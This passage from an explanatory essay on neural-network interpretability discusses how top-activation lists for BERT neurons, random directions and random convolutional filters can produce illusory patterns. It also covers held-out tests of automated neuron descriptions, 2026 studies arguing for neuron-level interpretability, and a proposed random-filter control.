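The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences than in the neurons' lists, so they weren't simply imagining them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's list is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning. Because there were so few lists, neurons could still produce patterns more or less often than random directions, by up to about 20 percentage points.

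Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the corpora, but this average seems to come from very few neurons. The paper gives the number of neurons as 25, which is also the sum of its counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6). If 25 is the number of lists rather than of distinct neurons, at most five neurons can have had a list from every corpus.

### Why random directions produce patterns

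Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the corpora differ so much that a simple linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The top sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore lie in different regions of the vector space, even when they activate a neuron equally.

However, when the researchers compared the top ten sentences from two corpora, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence in the other in 62% of comparisons. The lower list then shows what the neuron responds to at moderate activations, which may differ from what it responds to at its strongest. Printing the activations next to the sentences would show readers when this happens.

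Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one question about song lyrics scores highly in some direction, other questions about song lyrics probably do too, so they appear in the same list. To check this, the researchers compared the distances among a list's sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so similarity between neighbours may be only part of the explanation.

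The third reason is that annotators differ. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

Unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in 56 of those lists. The illusion remained when the researchers left out these outliers.

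BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but top lists are a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. In any one corpus, the count rose at every step or fell at every step for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The relation held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, so most of these relations depend on the corpus, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

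### Scores for untrained transformers

A random direction in BERT still uses vectors that BERT learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language models themselves to see what a list can look like without any training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They studied sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. Researchers use these units, called latents, because they often seem easier to interpret than neurons. The test had four steps:

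1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations at one layer, using 100 million tokens of text.
2. Choose 100 of its latents at random and collect texts that activate each one.
3. Have a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what activates the latent.
4. Mark words in other examples and have Llama judge from the description whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

Heap and colleagues measured success with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. They compared the trained model with three random versions. One had its original starting weights, one had new random weights throughout, and one had new random weights except in the tables that link tokens to vectors. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

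For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores across the layers, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, random versions scored relatively low. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference between trained and random models. The score can therefore be informative for some models, but a high score alone doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

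The control suggests that random models can score well because an untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, so a latent can respond reliably to one particular word. The description "fires on the word 'river'" would then be correct and predict new examples well. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. They propose this spread as a rough sign of abstraction, and leave the exact cause of the similar scores open.

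The results cover one family of models and one training corpus for the autoencoders, and one language model wrote all the descriptions. The autoencoders were trained even when the transformer was random, so they could pick up regularities that a randomly chosen neuron might not show. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a random model for comparison, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

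### Testing a description on new examples

The fourth step of that procedure, the held-out test, is still a clear improvement on reading a list. Someone who reads ten top examples can usually find a description that fits them, and nothing in the list can prove it wrong. In the test, the reader writes the description first and then uses it to predict which new examples will activate the neuron. Some of the new examples must leave the neuron inactive, because otherwise a description as broad as "any English text" would predict every result correctly.

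Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, automated the whole process for a six-layer language model. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts with the highest activations and split them in half. A program used one half to build a graph of the words that activate the neuron and the contexts in which they do so. It then used the graph to predict where the neuron would exceed half its maximum activation in the other ten texts. For 50 neurons in each layer, the average F1 score on these strongly activating tokens fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last. A list of examples wouldn't have shown how much worse the graphs were for later layers. But all the test texts came from the top 20, so the scores don't show how well the graphs predict activations in ordinary text.

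Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a wider range of examples in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their top contexts. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, with half of the examples doing so.

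| Model | Share classified correctly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Ordinary transformer with the same number of neurons | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | – |

The low scores of the ordinary transformers show that the test can reject descriptions. The sparse transformer's higher score is good evidence that short descriptions fit its neurons. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. But the comparison models were all trained, so the table doesn't show how close an untrained sparse model would come to 0.866. All the models were also trained only on children's stories, and a neuron for "loud noises" might respond to something else in legal documents.

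### The case for single neurons in 2026

Several 2026 studies conclude that neurons in ordinary language models are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. These studies examine neurons inside MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the numbers in BERT's final sentence vector, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

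*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

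He also argues that examples in a list can look unrelated when they aren't. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last stages would probably report two unrelated patterns. The three lists for neuron 221 could have a hidden connection like this, but a description that mentions only song lyrics would still be wrong.

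*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The second result is impressive because a description that only summarised the top examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

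The 95% is harder to interpret because random text is easy to tell apart from the phrases a filter detects. Suppose someone describes the Yelp filter from the earlier analysis as detecting an intensifier followed by praise. Of 100 new trigrams above the filter's threshold, this description might fit 83 and miss 17 of the "go wrong" type. If it also fits only one of 100 random trigrams below the threshold, its accuracy is 91%. But if the 100 low-scoring trigrams are chosen to resemble the high-scoring ones, the same description of the same filter might fit 30 of them, which lowers its accuracy to 76.5%.

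testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results of Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues are based on. The post proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt. These would be demanding versions of the second-corpus control.

Tests on other models have already qualified one of the findings. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in their model's selected expert blocks and switched off the rest, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest 21.5%. The largest model's share was still about twenty times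 as many as the smallest model kept, so a complete explanation of one of its predictions would involve many more neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its top inputs would look unrelated, but it has the same effect in both texts. An automated description of what activates it does not mention "John". This is another reason to print a filter's output weights next to its phrases.

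The result doesn't rule out the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. A neuron could contribute one concept at a time but different concepts in different corpora. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using top passages, descriptions and effects on output, and then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lists of top passages can therefore help find useful neurons, as long as someone then tests the choice.

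### A convolutional filter on a second corpus

Unlike a neuron in BERT, a first-layer filter gives the same n-gram the same activation in every text, because its activation is a dot product with the vectors of a few words. A second corpus can change which n-grams appear in the list and how often the filter selects them, but not their scores. This doesn't hold for filters in later layers, which may receive values that depend on the rest of the text.

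Lists from different corpora can therefore be merged and sorted on one scale. Suppose a filter's best trigrams in product reviews score between 7 and 9, and its best trigrams in news score between 3 and 4. The news list then shows only the strongest matches available in that corpus, and isn't evidence that the filter has a second meaning. If the news trigrams score 10 instead, the filter responds to something that was missing from the review list.

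This could happen with the electronics filter of Jacovi and colleagues that gives "england" a high score in third position. A sports news corpus would contain many trigrams ending in "england", and some might reach the top of the list. Searching the vocabulary for high-scoring words identifies such cases in advance, and the second corpus shows which of them occur in real text.

A phrase can score the same in two corpora but mean different things. In a collection of repair manuals, "go wrong when" would introduce a fault, but the Yelp filter would still score it as praise. A researcher who moves the classifier to new data should therefore read the phrases in context again. The change of data can also affect accuracy, as it did with the surnames that helped on newsgroup posts but not on web pages.

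A frequency cloud would change much more than an activation list. "In Iraq" could be the largest phrase for World in one year's news and a minor one in another's, even with the same network.

### What a random filter would list

Random weights can also produce a coherent-looking list for a convolutional filter, and a short calculation shows why. Let u and v be the joined word vectors of two n-grams, and let f be a filter whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. Across many such filters, the correlation between the two activations is

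corr(u · f, v · f) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The right-hand side is the cosine similarity of the two n-grams, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction.

In the news-based word vectors discussed earlier, "good" and "bad" have a similarity of 0.71. If all the words have vectors of equal length, the similarity between "was very good" and "was very bad" is (1 + 1 + 0.71)/3 = 0.90. A random filter that gives the first phrase an activation of 4.0 will give the second about 3.6 on average. So phrases with shared or similar words tend to reach the top of the list together, and a reader could easily conclude that the random filter detects strong opinions.

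Networks that don't use word vectors are also affected, but less so. If each word has its own weights, as in Johnson and Zhang's network, a random filter's responses to "good" and "bad" are unrelated, but its responses to two trigrams with the same words in two of the three positions still have a correlation of 2/3. So a word that recurs throughout a list, such as "not", shows what the filter responds to, but it doesn't prove that training produced this response.

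Across random filters, the spread of an n-gram's activations is proportional to the length of its vector, |u|, so n-grams with long vectors will be near the top of many lists. Similarly, a few unusual Quora questions filled the lists of many BERT neurons. Phrases that appear under many unrelated filters may be there because their vectors are long.

With general-purpose word vectors, a random filter should tend to mix praise and criticism because their vectors are similar. A list that contains only praise is therefore better evidence that training shaped the filter than a list that contains only adjectives. But if the network also adjusted its word vectors to the sentiment labels, it may have moved "good" and "bad" apart. Even a random filter might then separate praise from criticism because of the trained vectors.

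A practical control for a convolutional classifier could have these steps:

1. For each trained filter, create a random filter of the same width, with weights that have the same mean and spread.
2. List the ten highest-scoring n-grams for each filter, using the same texts and the trained word vectors.
3. Add lists of ten n-grams drawn at random.
4. Mix all the lists and have two people look for patterns without knowing where each list came from.
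5. Repeat the random-filter lists with the word vectors from before training.

With 50 lists of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 20 percentage points between trained and random filters. If readers found patterns in 85% of the trained lists and 80% of the random ones, the patterns would be weak evidence of what the filters had learned. If random filters produced many more patterns over the trained word vectors than over the original ones, training would have changed the vectors in a way that readers could see, and describing individual filters would miss part of what the network had learned.
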